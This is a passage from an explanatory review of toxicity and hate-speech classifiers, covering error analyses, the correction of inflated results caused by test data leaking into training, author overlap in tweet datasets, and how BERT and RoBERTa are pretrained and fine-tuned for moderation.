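On the Wikipedia comments, all ten networks had a higher AUC than the character n-gram model, but only four had a higher macro-F1. The rare classes explain at least part of this gap, since macro-F1 gives threats the same weight as general toxicity. The whole dataset contains only 689 threats, which is little training data for a network with many thousands of weights. On that class, the n-gram model had an F1 of 0.74 and the GRU with attention 0.71. On Twitter, all ten networks beat the n-gram model overall, but the GRU with attention again had a lower F1 on the small hate speech class, at 0.49 compared with 0.51.

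FastText uses subword pieces to handle misspellings, but this brought no consistent benefit. It outperformed GloVe in two of the five network designs on Wikipedia and two of the five on Twitter. The comparison isn't clean, because van Aken and colleagues trained fastText on 95 million Wikipedia discussion comments and used GloVe vectors trained on a large collection of tweets. Still, the advantage of subword pieces can't have been very large.

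They then examined the ensemble's errors. On Wikipedia, it missed 1,794 toxic comments and raised 1,581 false alarms, and they examined 200 of each. On Twitter, they examined all 55 missed hateful tweets and all 58 false alarms. One comment can fall into several rows.

| | Missed, Wikipedia | Missed, Twitter | False alarms, Wikipedia | False alarms, Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful label | 23% | 9% | 53% | 10% |
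| No swear word | 50% | 18% | – | – |
| Contains a swear word | – | – | 60% | 77% |
| Rare or unknown words | 30% | 43% | 8% | 17% |
| Rhetorical question | 21% | 10% | – | – |
| Metaphor or comparison | 16% | none | – | – |
| Sarcasm or irony | 11% | none | – | – |
| Quotes or mentions abuse | – | – | 17% | 8% |

Van Aken and colleagues judged that more than half of the ensemble's false positives on Wikipedia comments were in fact toxic by Jigsaw's definition. If the samples are representative, about 1,250 of its 3,375 errors, or 37%, had questionable labels. The true F1 was not necessarily much higher, because they checked only the errors, and some of the ensemble's correct answers presumably match wrong labels. They also knew which comments the ensemble had flagged. Still, a difference of 0.015 between the baseline and the ensemble is hard to interpret on data with this many disputed labels.

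Most of the other errors involved the presence or absence of swear words. The ensemble tended to miss abuse that contained none, such as "she looks like a horse", and to flag harmless comments that contained one, such as an apology in which the writer calls himself an asshole. It also flagged an editor's comment reporting the removal of an antisemitic remark. A human reader can judge each of these comments from the words around the key phrase. The recurrent networks received those words in order but didn't make enough use of them. Other comments require knowledge from outside the text. For example, a reader has to know that a sockpuppet is a fake second account to recognize "Who are you a sockpuppet for?" as an accusation.

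### Why the baseline stayed close

Character-based and word-based models capture different information. The networks of Pavlopoulos and colleagues represented every unknown spelling with the same vector, which discarded the information that character n-grams use best. On their Fox News comments, Gao and Huang found that a regression model using character n-grams and an LSTM with attention had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.504 and 0.499, but caught different comments. Only the regression model caught the deliberate misspelling "femanazis", while only the LSTM caught "blacks Love being victims", in which no single word is hateful.

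Combining the regression model with the neural network therefore helps. Gao and Huang first gave both models information from outside the comment. The regression model reached an F1 of 0.542 with the article's headline, the user's name and some extra word features, while the network did best with only the headline, at 0.548. Taking the higher of the two models' scores for each comment raised F1 to 0.600. Part of the gain came from flagging more comments, since recall rose to 0.678 while precision fell to 0.539, but AUC also improved, from 0.778 for the better model to 0.794. Van Aken and colleagues saw the same pattern on Wikipedia. The predictions of two GRU networks with different embeddings had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the GRU with attention and the character n-gram model, so adding a second network to an ensemble helps less than adding the older baseline.

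Easy comments probably contain obvious words that any of these models can pick up, while many of the hard ones probably can't be judged from the text alone. In their follow-up on Gazzetta, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave the GRU a learned vector for each regular user as well as the comment. AUC rose from 79.24 to 80.71, several times the gain from attention on the same training data. One of their examples is a comment that reads, in translation, "Ooooh, down to Pireaus...", which the moderators had rejected as the opening of an abusive chant. The plain GRU gave it a 0.34 probability of rejection, and the version with user vectors gave it 0.72, because moderators had rejected most of the user's earlier comments. The drawback is that the same sentence can pass or fail depending on who posts it, and a user with a bad record has a harder time getting a harmless comment published.

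In 2017, Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% for an LSTM-based method on the tweets where Waseem and Hovy had reached about 74%. This gain was far larger than the improvements described above, but the figure later needed correcting.

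## The 93 per cent result on hateful tweets and its correction, 2017 to 2019

In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017) classified Waseem and Hovy's tweets as racist, sexist or neither and reported an F1 of 0.930, compared with 0.753 for their character n-gram baseline. A second team soon reported 0.94 on the same tweets. Both figures were far too high because test tweets had leaked into the training data. The first paper's 18-point gain had looked like a breakthrough because neural networks had mostly beaten n-grams by only a point or two on other datasets. After correction, neither model clearly beats a well-built n-gram classifier, and both do badly on tweets by people not in the training set.

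### An LSTM followed by decision trees

The method of Badjatiya and colleagues has two stages. First, an LSTM learns to classify the tweets. Each word starts with a random vector of 200 numbers, and training adjusts these vectors along with the LSTM's own weights. The second stage discards the LSTM and keeps only the word vectors. It represents a tweet of *k* words by their average,

v = (x<sub>1</sub> + … + x<sub>k</sub>) / k

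and passes v to a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the 17th number in v is above 0.3. Boosting builds many trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones.

They scored each method by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Their F1 is an average across classes, weighted by class size. TF-IDF in the table means word counts that give extra weight to words found in few tweets.

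| Method | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Character n-grams, logistic regression | 0.753 |
| TF-IDF, support vector machine | 0.816 |
| LSTM, random starting vectors | 0.804 |
| LSTM, GloVe starting vectors | 0.808 |
| CNN, GloVe starting vectors | 0.839 |
| LSTM, GloVe starting vectors, then trees | 0.848 |
| CNN, either kind of starting vector, then trees | 0.864 |
| LSTM, random starting vectors, then trees | 0.930 |

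The LSTM alone did slightly worse than a support vector machine on word counts. The jump to 0.930 came entirely from the second stage, which is odd because averaging the vectors discards word order, the main reason to use an LSTM. It is also odd that random starting vectors beat GloVe by eight points, since the GloVe vectors were trained on two billion tweets and the random ones only on the 16,000 labelled tweets. Badjatiya and colleagues called this result surprising but did not explain it.

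### Three copies of every hateful tweet

In *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Agrawal and Awekar (2018) trained four kinds of network on the same tweets, on Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, and on 12,000 question-and-answer pairs from Formspring, a site popular with teenagers. Bullying posts were a minority in all three datasets (only 825 on Formspring), and the networks missed many of them. To address this, Agrawal and Awekar oversampled the bullying posts by including each one three times.

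This raised the F1 of a bidirectional LSTM with attention and random starting word vectors from 0.44 to 0.90 on Formspring, from 0.70 to 0.96 for racist tweets, from 0.65 to 0.93 for sexist tweets and from 0.76 to 0.88 on Wikipedia. Their best Twitter result, 0.94, came from the same kind of network with word vectors carried over from another dataset.

Copying a post adds no information. Training on three copies of a post has the same effect as counting an error on it three times, which makes the network more likely to label posts as bullying. One would expect this to raise recall and lower precision, but on Formspring both rose, recall from 0.40 to 0.98 and precision from 0.52 to 0.84.

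Without the oversampled copies, the network did worse on the Twitter data than logistic regression on single words, which scored 0.738 for racism and 0.762 for sexism. Agrawal and Awekar's conclusion that deep networks outperform traditional models therefore depends on the oversampling, and they reported no oversampled results for the traditional models.

### The two errors

Arango, Pérez and Poblete wanted to test both models on other datasets, and found the errors when they read the published code. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019) describes these errors. They first ran each program as published and got nearly the original scores. Then they made one correction to each and ran it again.

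In Badjatiya and colleagues' code, the LSTM learned its word vectors from the whole dataset, and only the decision trees were limited to the training part. If a hashtag occurs only in one sexist tweet in the test part, a proper evaluation leaves it with its random starting vector, which is useless to the trees. But if the LSTM trains on that tweet, it shifts the hashtag's vector towards values that produce the output "sexist", and the average of the tweet's word vectors then contains information about the tweet's label. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, had already noticed this flaw. Their paper is a later version of *Author Profiling for Abuse Detection* (2018), which came out eleven months before Arango and colleagues' corrections. Mishra and colleagues suggested that the randomly initialized vectors had overfitted to particular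 tweets, which would also explain why these vectors did better than GloVe.

Agrawal and Awekar's code made the copies before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could fall on both sides of the split. Their paper describes the copying as happening "in the training data", so a reader could not have found the error without checking the code.

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after Arango and colleagues' corrections.

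| Class | Badjatiya and colleagues, as published | Corrected | Agrawal and Awekar, as published | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 96.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 88.3 |
| Racist | 94.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 89.3 | 60.9 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |

The first model's 20-point drop slightly overstates the error in its original result, because macro-F1 weights the two small classes more heavily than the weighted F1 in the 2017 paper. Arango and colleagues also report a score of 80.7 for the corrected model, which they call a micro-average. It appears to be a weighted average, since its precision, recall and F1 differ, and in a true micro-average over single-label texts they would be equal. By this measure, the two-stage model scores slightly below the support vector machine (81.6) and about the same as the LSTM alone (80.4), so the trees had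 added almost nothing. The comparison is approximate, because Arango and colleagues could retrieve only 14,949 of the tweets.

The rest of the 18-point gain came from a weak baseline. Mishra and colleagues rebuilt the two-stage method with GloVe starting vectors and a GRU in place of the LSTM, and got a weighted F1 of 82.4. Their GRU classifier reached 83.5, and their logistic regression on character n-grams reached 83.8, more than eight points above what Badjatiya and colleagues had reported for the same kind of model.

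### How many test tweets had a twin

Arango and colleagues also tried to calculate how much a classifier could gain from the copies alone. They imagine three copies of every hateful tweet and a random split with 15% of the data in the test part. The appendix derives the probability that a given tweet ends up in both parts:

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

Subtracting the probabilities of the two other possibilities from 1 gives the same number, 1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³. They then consider a trivial classifier that labels a test tweet hateful if the tweet also occurs in the training set, and take its recall to be 38%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, its average F1 is 66%.

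The 38% is correct as a probability, but it is not the classifier's recall. Recall is a share of the copies in the test part, and most hateful tweets have no copy there. For 1,000 hateful tweets, and so 3,000 copies, the expected numbers are:

| Copies in the test part | Tweets | Test copies | Twin in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 614 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 325 | 325 | yes |
| 2 | 57 | 115 | yes |
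| 3 | 3 | 10 | no |

Of the 450 copies in the test part, 440 (98%) have at least one other copy in the training part. The proportion is 1 − 0.15², because a test copy has no match in the training part only if both of the other copies also landed in the test part. The argument depends on this figure, which gives the trivial classifier an average F1 of about 99% instead of 66%. The error made Arango and colleagues' case look weaker than it is.

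Agrawal and Awekar used five-fold cross-validation, with 20% of the data in each test part, so about 96% of the bullying posts they tested had a copy in the training data. A network that memorized those copies and caught 40% of the other bullying posts, its recall when no posts were duplicated, would have a recall of 0.98, the same figure they reported on Formspring.

The copies also changed the mix of posts in the test set. At a precision of 0.52, a classifier makes 48 false alarms for every 52 correct flags. Tripling the bullying posts raises the correct flags to 156 but leaves the false alarms at 48, so precision rises to 0.76 even if the classifier is no better. This accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in precision on Formspring.

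Emmery and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, found the copying error independently, after they failed to reproduce the benefit of oversampling. They checked the published code and found that every bullying post in the test set was also in the training set. When they copied posts only after the split, a bidirectional LSTM scored 0.396 on Formspring, compared with 0.363 without copying and 0.86 in Agrawal and Awekar's paper. A support vector machine using simple word features scored 0.454. Emmery and colleagues wrote to Agrawal and Awekar in March 2019, but by October they had received no confirmation and the code was unchanged.

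### A replication that repeated the error

Before anyone had reported the copying error, Dadvar and Eckert (2018), in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, set out to check Agrawal and Awekar's results and declared them successfully reproduced. They used the same three datasets and also tripled the bullying posts. They then applied the method to about 54,000 YouTube comments, where F1 rose from between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the word vectors, to between 0.86 and 0.92. Precision and recall again rose together, so they had almost certainly copied the posts before splitting the data too. Repeating the same procedure could confirm that the published numbers were real output, but not that the procedure measured what it was supposed to, and the new dataset only made the method look more widely applicable.

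After the correction, *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) still cited Badjatiya and colleagues as showing that neural networks perform 13 to 20% better than traditional classifiers.

### Two people wrote most of the hateful tweets

Waseem and Hovy's tweets have another problem even when the data is split correctly. In the version that Arango and colleagues retrieved, two of the 1,590 users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Their paper gives two slightly different sets of shares for this pair. In the description of the data, one user wrote 40% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote more than 90% of the racist ones, while in the later analysis the shares are 44% and 96%. The second set fits the 65% better because, with 20% of the tweets sexist and 12% racist, it implies about 64%.

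A random split puts tweets by both users in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues point out that a rule could then score well using only the author of each tweet. It would label everything by the first user sexist, everything by the second racist and everything else harmless, and they put its F1 at 87%. The shares of 44% and 96% do give a weighted-average F1 of 87%, but a macro-F1 of only about 84%. Either way, the rule scores higher than both corrected networks.

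The networks were given the text of each tweet without the account name. But people who tweet hundreds of times about one subject reuse the same hashtags, names and phrases, and a model can learn these as signs of hate. Mishra and colleagues showed how much the author's identity can reveal in this dataset by training a classifier only on author profiles built from who followed whom on Twitter. On sexist tweets, it had an F1 of 70.9 out of 100, compared with 72.1 for a classifier that used character n-grams from the tweets themselves. On racist tweets, its F1 was 0.6. Only five accounts in their copy of the data had posted any racist tweets, and these accounts had few connections or resembled other users in the network.

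To keep models from benefiting by recognizing authors, Arango and colleagues split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. They reduced the labels to hateful and not hateful, and averaged the results over three such splits. Badjatiya and colleagues' model had a macro-F1 of 43.9. Agrawal and Awekar's had 34.9 and found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. Labelling every tweet not hateful would have given a macro-F1 of about 32 on the same splits.

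These scores probably exaggerate how much the models had relied on recognizing individual users. In one of the three splits, all 4,099 hateful training tweets came from at most four users, and in every split, a single user supplied all the racist ones. A classifier trained on racist tweets from only one person is unlikely to recognize racism from another, whether or not it has learned that person's habits. The experiment still shows that a high score on a random split of this dataset is very weak evidence of how well a model will classify tweets from users outside its training data.

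### Tweets from another dataset

A more direct test is to train on one dataset and evaluate on another. Arango and colleagues trained both models on all of the Waseem and Hovy tweets they had, then tested them on 9,000 tweets, 3,783 of them hateful, from the SemEval 2019 competition's task on hate speech against immigrants and women. Each model found only about one in eight of the hateful tweets, so F1 on the hateful class was about 21.

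To limit the influence of prolific users on the training data, Arango and colleagues then kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class. This left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful, to which they added 1,430 hateful tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues. On the SemEval tweets, F1 for the hateful class rose to 52.8 for one model and 62.3 for the other, although the new training set was less than half the size of the old one. Arango and colleagues take this as evidence that the distribution of users matters.

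| Model and training data | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | F1, hateful class | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badjatiya and colleagues, original | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21.1 | 47.5 |
| Badjatiya and colleagues, rebalanced | 64.4% | 57.6% | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Agrawal and Awekar, original | 13.2% | 6.5% | 21.6 | 47.2 |
| Agrawal and Awekar, rebalanced | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62.3 | 54.1 |

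The F1 scores greatly overstate the improvement. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59.2, higher than one of the rebalanced models and only three points below the other. Mostly, the models had become much more likely to flag any tweet, hateful or not. For Badjatiya and colleagues' model, the gap between the share of hateful tweets flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged fell from 8 points to 7, so it was no better at telling them apart. For Agrawal and Awekar's model, the gap grew from 7 points to 20, which looks like a real gain.

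Even that gain may not come from changing the number of tweets per user. Rebalancing also raised the hateful share of the training set from 32% to 42% and added tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with different search terms and a different definition of hate speech. Separating these effects would require a training set that differed from the original only in the number of tweets per user.

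On a split of the new training set with no shared users, the models had macro-F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8, close to the corrected scores on the original data. But every tweet added from Davidson and colleagues' collection was hateful, so a model could correctly classify nearly half of the hateful tweets by recognizing which collection they came from.

These models also did badly in other tests on new data. In Agrawal and Awekar's experiments, a network trained on the tweets had an F1 of 0.07 on Formspring and 0.10 on Wikipedia, with a recall of at most 0.05. Some of that loss comes from differences in what the datasets label, because a network trained to find racism and sexism would not necessarily flag a personal insult. The network trained on Wikipedia attacks did much better on Formspring, with an F1 of 0.58. BERT models later also lost performance on unfamiliar datasets.

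### Language or users

Arango and colleagues could cap the number of tweets per user only because Davidson privately told them which tweets shared an author. The SemEval organizers declined their request for the same information, citing European privacy law but mainly arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language, not users. Arango and colleagues replied in their paper that hate speech detection is about both, and asked dataset creators to at least disclose when a large share of the messages comes from the same people.

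The organizers' principle is reasonable for the classifier, since an author's bad record should not count against a harmless post. But to check that a model relies on language, researchers have to test it on authors it has not seen, so they need to know which posts share an author. Arbitrary user numbers would be enough. They would still carry some privacy risk, because anyone could use them to link all of a person's tweets in the dataset, and the text of a single tweet is often enough to find its author through a search engine.

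## How BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained and fine-tuned for classification

The recurrent classifiers of 2015 to 2018 gave each word the same initial vector in every sentence and had to learn how words combine from the labelled comments alone. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 revision of it, are first pretrained on billions of words of ordinary text, from which they learn how words affect one another. Fine-tuning then adapts the whole network to a task such as detecting toxicity.

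### The intermediate step: ELMo and ULMFiT

Two methods from early 2018 each supplied part of this approach. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) described ELMo, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM. They trained it on about 30 million sentences to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo's vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so "sick" gets different vectors in "off work sick" and "sick in the head". The researchers then froze the network and passed a weighted sum of its layers, alongside ordinary word vectors, to a separate classifier, which still started from random weights.

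Howard and Ruder (2018) proposed ULMFiT, which reuses the whole pretrained network, in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They trained a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued that training on text from the task, and finally added a small classifier on top. Training the last stage too aggressively can erase what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so they unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the top. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled examples.

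In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) also fine-tuned the whole model, but they replaced the LSTM with a transformer encoder, in which each word's vector depends on the words on both sides at every layer.

### Splitting the text

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and fragments. A word in the vocabulary stays whole. The tokenizer splits any other word by taking the longest piece that matches its beginning, then the longest that matches what is left, and so on. "Flightless" becomes *flight* and *less*. In a Wikipedia comment that *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* uses as an example, "vandalizing" becomes *van*, *dal* and *izing*.

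The program also puts a special marker at the start of the text and another at the end. If every word has its own entry, "You are not an idiot." becomes eight pieces: five words, a full stop and two markers.

Each piece has a learned vector of 768 numbers. BERT adds a second learned vector for the piece's position, because the rest of the network would otherwise be blind to word order. "You are smart, he is an idiot" and "He is smart, you are an idiot" contain the same words. (A third vector indicates which of two sentences the piece belongs to, which matters only for tasks with paired texts.)

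### Self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its central operation, self-attention, gives every piece a new vector that mixes in information from all the other pieces. Three tables of learned weights turn each piece's vector x into a *query* q = xW<sup>Q</sup>, a *key* k = xW<sup>K</sup> and a *value* v = xW<sup>V</sup>. The product of one piece's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second's value. With the queries, keys and values of all the pieces stacked into tables Q, K and V,

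Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d<sub>k</sub>) V

where d<sub>k</sub> is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

The table shows how the layer computes one entry of the new vector for "idiot" in the three-word input "not an idiot", using invented numbers and d<sub>k</sub> = 4.

| | not | an | idiot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
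| Query of "idiot" × key of this word | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Divided by √4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight after softmax | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| One entry of this word's value | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The new entry is 0.665 × (−1) + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 3, or 0.07. Without "not", the weights for "an" and "idiot" would be 0.27 and 0.73, and the entry would be 2.2. The same word therefore gets a different vector after a negation. In a trained network, no single entry has such a clear meaning, but context changes a word's vector in the same way.

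Dividing by √d<sub>k</sub> prevents large dot products from slowing learning. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d<sub>k</sub>. Queries and keys in BERT-base have 64 entries, so their dot products would typically be around 8 in magnitude. Softmax would then give nearly all the attention to one word, and small changes in the network's weights would barely affect the output, which makes learning slow. Dividing by 8 brings the typical magnitude back to 1.

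BERT-base runs twelve of these operations, or *heads*, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own tables of weights, so one can link a word to a negation while another links it to the person it describes. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another table of weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each piece separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and reducing them to 768 again. After the attention step and again after the feed-forward step, the layer adds the step's input to its output to preserve information from earlier layers, then rescales the result.

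BERT-base has 12 such layers. Each layer has about 7.1 million weights (4 × 768² for attention and 2 × 768 × 3,072 for the feed-forward network), so the 12 layers have about 85 million. The vectors for the 30,000 pieces add 23 million, which brings the total to nearly all of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

In a GRU, information from the first word of a comment can be lost in any later update of the memory. Self-attention connects any two pieces directly, and a computer can process all positions at once. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so 64 pieces make 4,096 pairs and 512 pieces make 262,144.

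### Predicting hidden words

BERT's main pretraining task is to fill in gaps in text. The program chooses 15% of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to minimize −log P(original piece | altered text) for each chosen piece. This requires no human labels. In "Don't listen to him, you are ___ an idiot", the opening words make "not" a likely answer, so to fill such gaps well the network has to learn something about how negation and reassurance work.

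A network that reads the text on both sides of a word can't learn by plain next-word prediction, because information about the word could leak into its own prediction through the other words' vectors. Replacing the word with a marker solves this, but the marker never appears in real comments. Pretraining therefore replaces only 80% of the word pieces chosen for prediction with the marker, swaps 10% for a random piece and leaves 10% unchanged. This mix matters little for a fine-tuned classifier. On MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Devlin and colleagues measured 84.2% accuracy with the mix and 84.3% when they always used the marker.

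BERT's developers also pretrained a version that used only the words to the left of each position. Accuracy at detecting paraphrases fell from 86.5% to 77.5%, but accuracy on SST-2, which involves judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, fell only from 92.6% to 92.1%. SST-2 is closer to toxicity detection than paraphrase detection is, so context from both sides may matter less for detecting toxicity than BERT's design suggests.

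The second pretraining task is *next-sentence prediction*. BERT receives two passages and predicts, from the final vector of the start marker, whether the second followed the first or came from elsewhere in the collection. It reached 97 to 98% accuracy. A random second passage usually has a different topic, which may make the task too easy to teach much.

BERT was pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with about 40 passes over the text. Pretraining BERT-base took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Books and Wikipedia contain little of the language found in comment sections, so BERT has to learn most of how people use insults during fine-tuning.

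### What RoBERTa changed

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed how it was trained. The team used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, adding news articles, web pages shared on Reddit, and stories, and trained on about sixteen times as many sequences. They dropped next-sentence prediction and hid different words each time a text came up, whereas BERT had reused each pattern of hidden words about four times. They also adopted an existing encoding with 50,000 pieces built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that it could represent any character.

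Their comparisons on the large model show which changes mattered most. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Text | Sequences per step × steps | MNLI | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 13 GB | 256 × 1,000,000 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia | 16 GB | 8,000 × 100,000 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 8,000 × 100,000 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 8,000 × 300,000 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
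| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 8,000 × 500,000 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

On both tasks, the first step brought more than half the total gain with nearly the same text, while training on ten times as much text added only 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from the first step to their improved procedure, but the model also trained on about three times as many sequences as BERT-large, which may explain much of that gain.

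Changes to the pretraining tasks had small effects. Masking different tokens on each pass changed accuracy from 92.5% to 92.9% on SST-2 and from 84.3% to 84.0% on MNLI. Devlin and colleagues found that removing next-sentence prediction hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues found that removing it did no harm or helped slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the BERT team may have removed the task but kept its paired input format, which would have made the comparison unfair.

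### Fine-tuning for toxicity

To turn BERT into a classifier, one takes the final vector h of the start marker, 768 numbers that by then draw on the whole text, and adds a linear layer:

z = Wh + b

Here z has one score per class. For two classes, W has 768 × 2 weights and b has 2 biases, so the new layer has 1,538 parameters. BERT-base has about 110 million pretrained parameters, so only about one parameter in 71,500 starts untrained.

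If the classes are mutually exclusive, as with hate speech, offensive and neither, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>), loss = −log p<sub>y</sub>

If labels can overlap, as in the Jigsaw data, each label gets its own sigmoid, p<sub>k</sub> = σ(z<sub>k</sub>), and the loss is the logistic regression cross-entropy summed over labels. Six labels require 768 × 6 + 6 = 4,614 new parameters.

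The new classification layer resembles the final layer of the GRU classifiers, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the pretrained weights beneath it. The adjustments are small. Devlin and colleagues recommend a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, of 0.00002 to 0.00005, at most half the peak rate used in pretraining. They train on 16 or 32 texts at a time and go through the data two to four times, which takes at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

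Toxicity researchers use similar settings. *problemConquero at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), an entry in a competition on offensive tweets, fine-tuned RoBERTa at a learning rate of 0.00003 and truncated tweets to 64 tokens. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa-base for one pass over 20,000 comments from news sites, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. This took 625 weight updates, compared with half a million in pretraining.

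### One sentence from text to score

Suppose someone writes "You are not an idiot." The program splits it into eight pieces and looks up a vector for each. Over twelve layers, the vector for "idiot" takes in information from "not", and the vector of the start marker takes in information from both. The linear layer then turns that vector into two scores, perhaps 1.2 for harmless and −0.6 for toxic. Softmax gives a toxic probability of

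exp(−0.6) / (exp(1.2) + exp(−0.6)) = 0.14

so at a threshold of 0.5 the comment passes. For "You are an idiot." the scores might be −2.0 and 2.4, with a toxic probability of 0.99.

If annotators had labelled the first sentence harmless, its training loss would be −log 0.86, or 0.15. If the network had given it a toxicity score of 0.9, the loss would be −log 0.1, or 2.3, and training would adjust the attention weights as well as the linear layer to reduce it.

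Pretraining makes it possible for a classifier to learn the right answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. If "idiot" appears almost only in toxic training comments, a fine-tuned model can keep its loss low by relying on that word and ignoring "not". Dhara and Sheth estimated how much each word contributed to their model's scores. In the false alarms they examined, the score often depended on a single negative or political word. They analysed selected examples, excluded borderline predictions, and did not count how often each kind of error occurred, so their analysis doesn't show how common the problem is.

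### Weighting rare labels

Dhara and Sheth's classifier was right on 94% of its test comments, but its F1 on the toxic class was 0.62. Only 316 of the 4,000 comments were toxic, and the model missed 120 of them. With so few toxic examples, ordinary cross-entropy mostly rewards getting harmless comments right. A common response is to multiply the loss on toxic examples by a weight *w*:

loss = −[w y log *f(x)* + (1 − y) log(1 − *f(x)*)]

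*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) handles the same problem with rare emotions by setting w to the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. On the Jigsaw data, w would be about 9 for toxicity and 323 for threats.

The evidence that class weighting helps is mixed. *CoGate-LSTM* (2025) reports that weights of 0.9 for toxic and 0.1 for harmless comments raised BERT's F1 from 77.4% to 81.2% on development data but lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 95.7% to 95.5%. In *AdamR at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), an entry in a competition on detecting sexism, weighting raised BERT-base's score from 0.785 to 0.789 and RoBERTa-base's from 0.791 to 0.800 on one dataset. It lowered the larger models' scores on that dataset and every model's score on a second one.

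A more elaborate alternative is *focal loss*, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so that easy examples count for less. In preliminary tests on finding toxic phrases in Urdu, *MUTEX* (2026) reports an F1 of 59.4% with focal loss and 60.0% with class weights.

Weighting the loss has partly the same effect as lowering the classification threshold. If a comment's true probability of being toxic is p and toxic comments are weighted w times as heavily as non-toxic ones, the score that minimizes the weighted loss is wp / (wp + 1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p = 1 / (1 + w). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1. Training without weights and lowering the threshold to 0.1 might have produced much of the same gain in F1. Weighting also makes the scores misleading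 as probabilities. With w = 323, the model should flag a comment as a threat once the chance that it is one exceeds 0.3%.

### Random seeds

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the starting values of the new linear layer and the order of the training comments. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on development data. Liu and colleagues instead report the median of five runs, which better predicts what someone else would get. The gains of 0.004 and 0.009 from weighting in *AdamR at SemEval-2023 Task 10* are small enough that a change of seed might produce them.

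Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual comments. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa models for toxicity with different seeds and found that the decision could change with the seed for about 30% of the texts. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can differ on at most 20% of texts, so the 30% figure suggests they compared many models, less accurate ones, or both. Any two of the models would probably differ on fewer texts. The models sometimes disagreed even where the human annotators had been unanimous, so the disputed texts were not all borderline. A majority vote over several models reduces the effect of any one seed but takes several times as much computation.

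### Long comments

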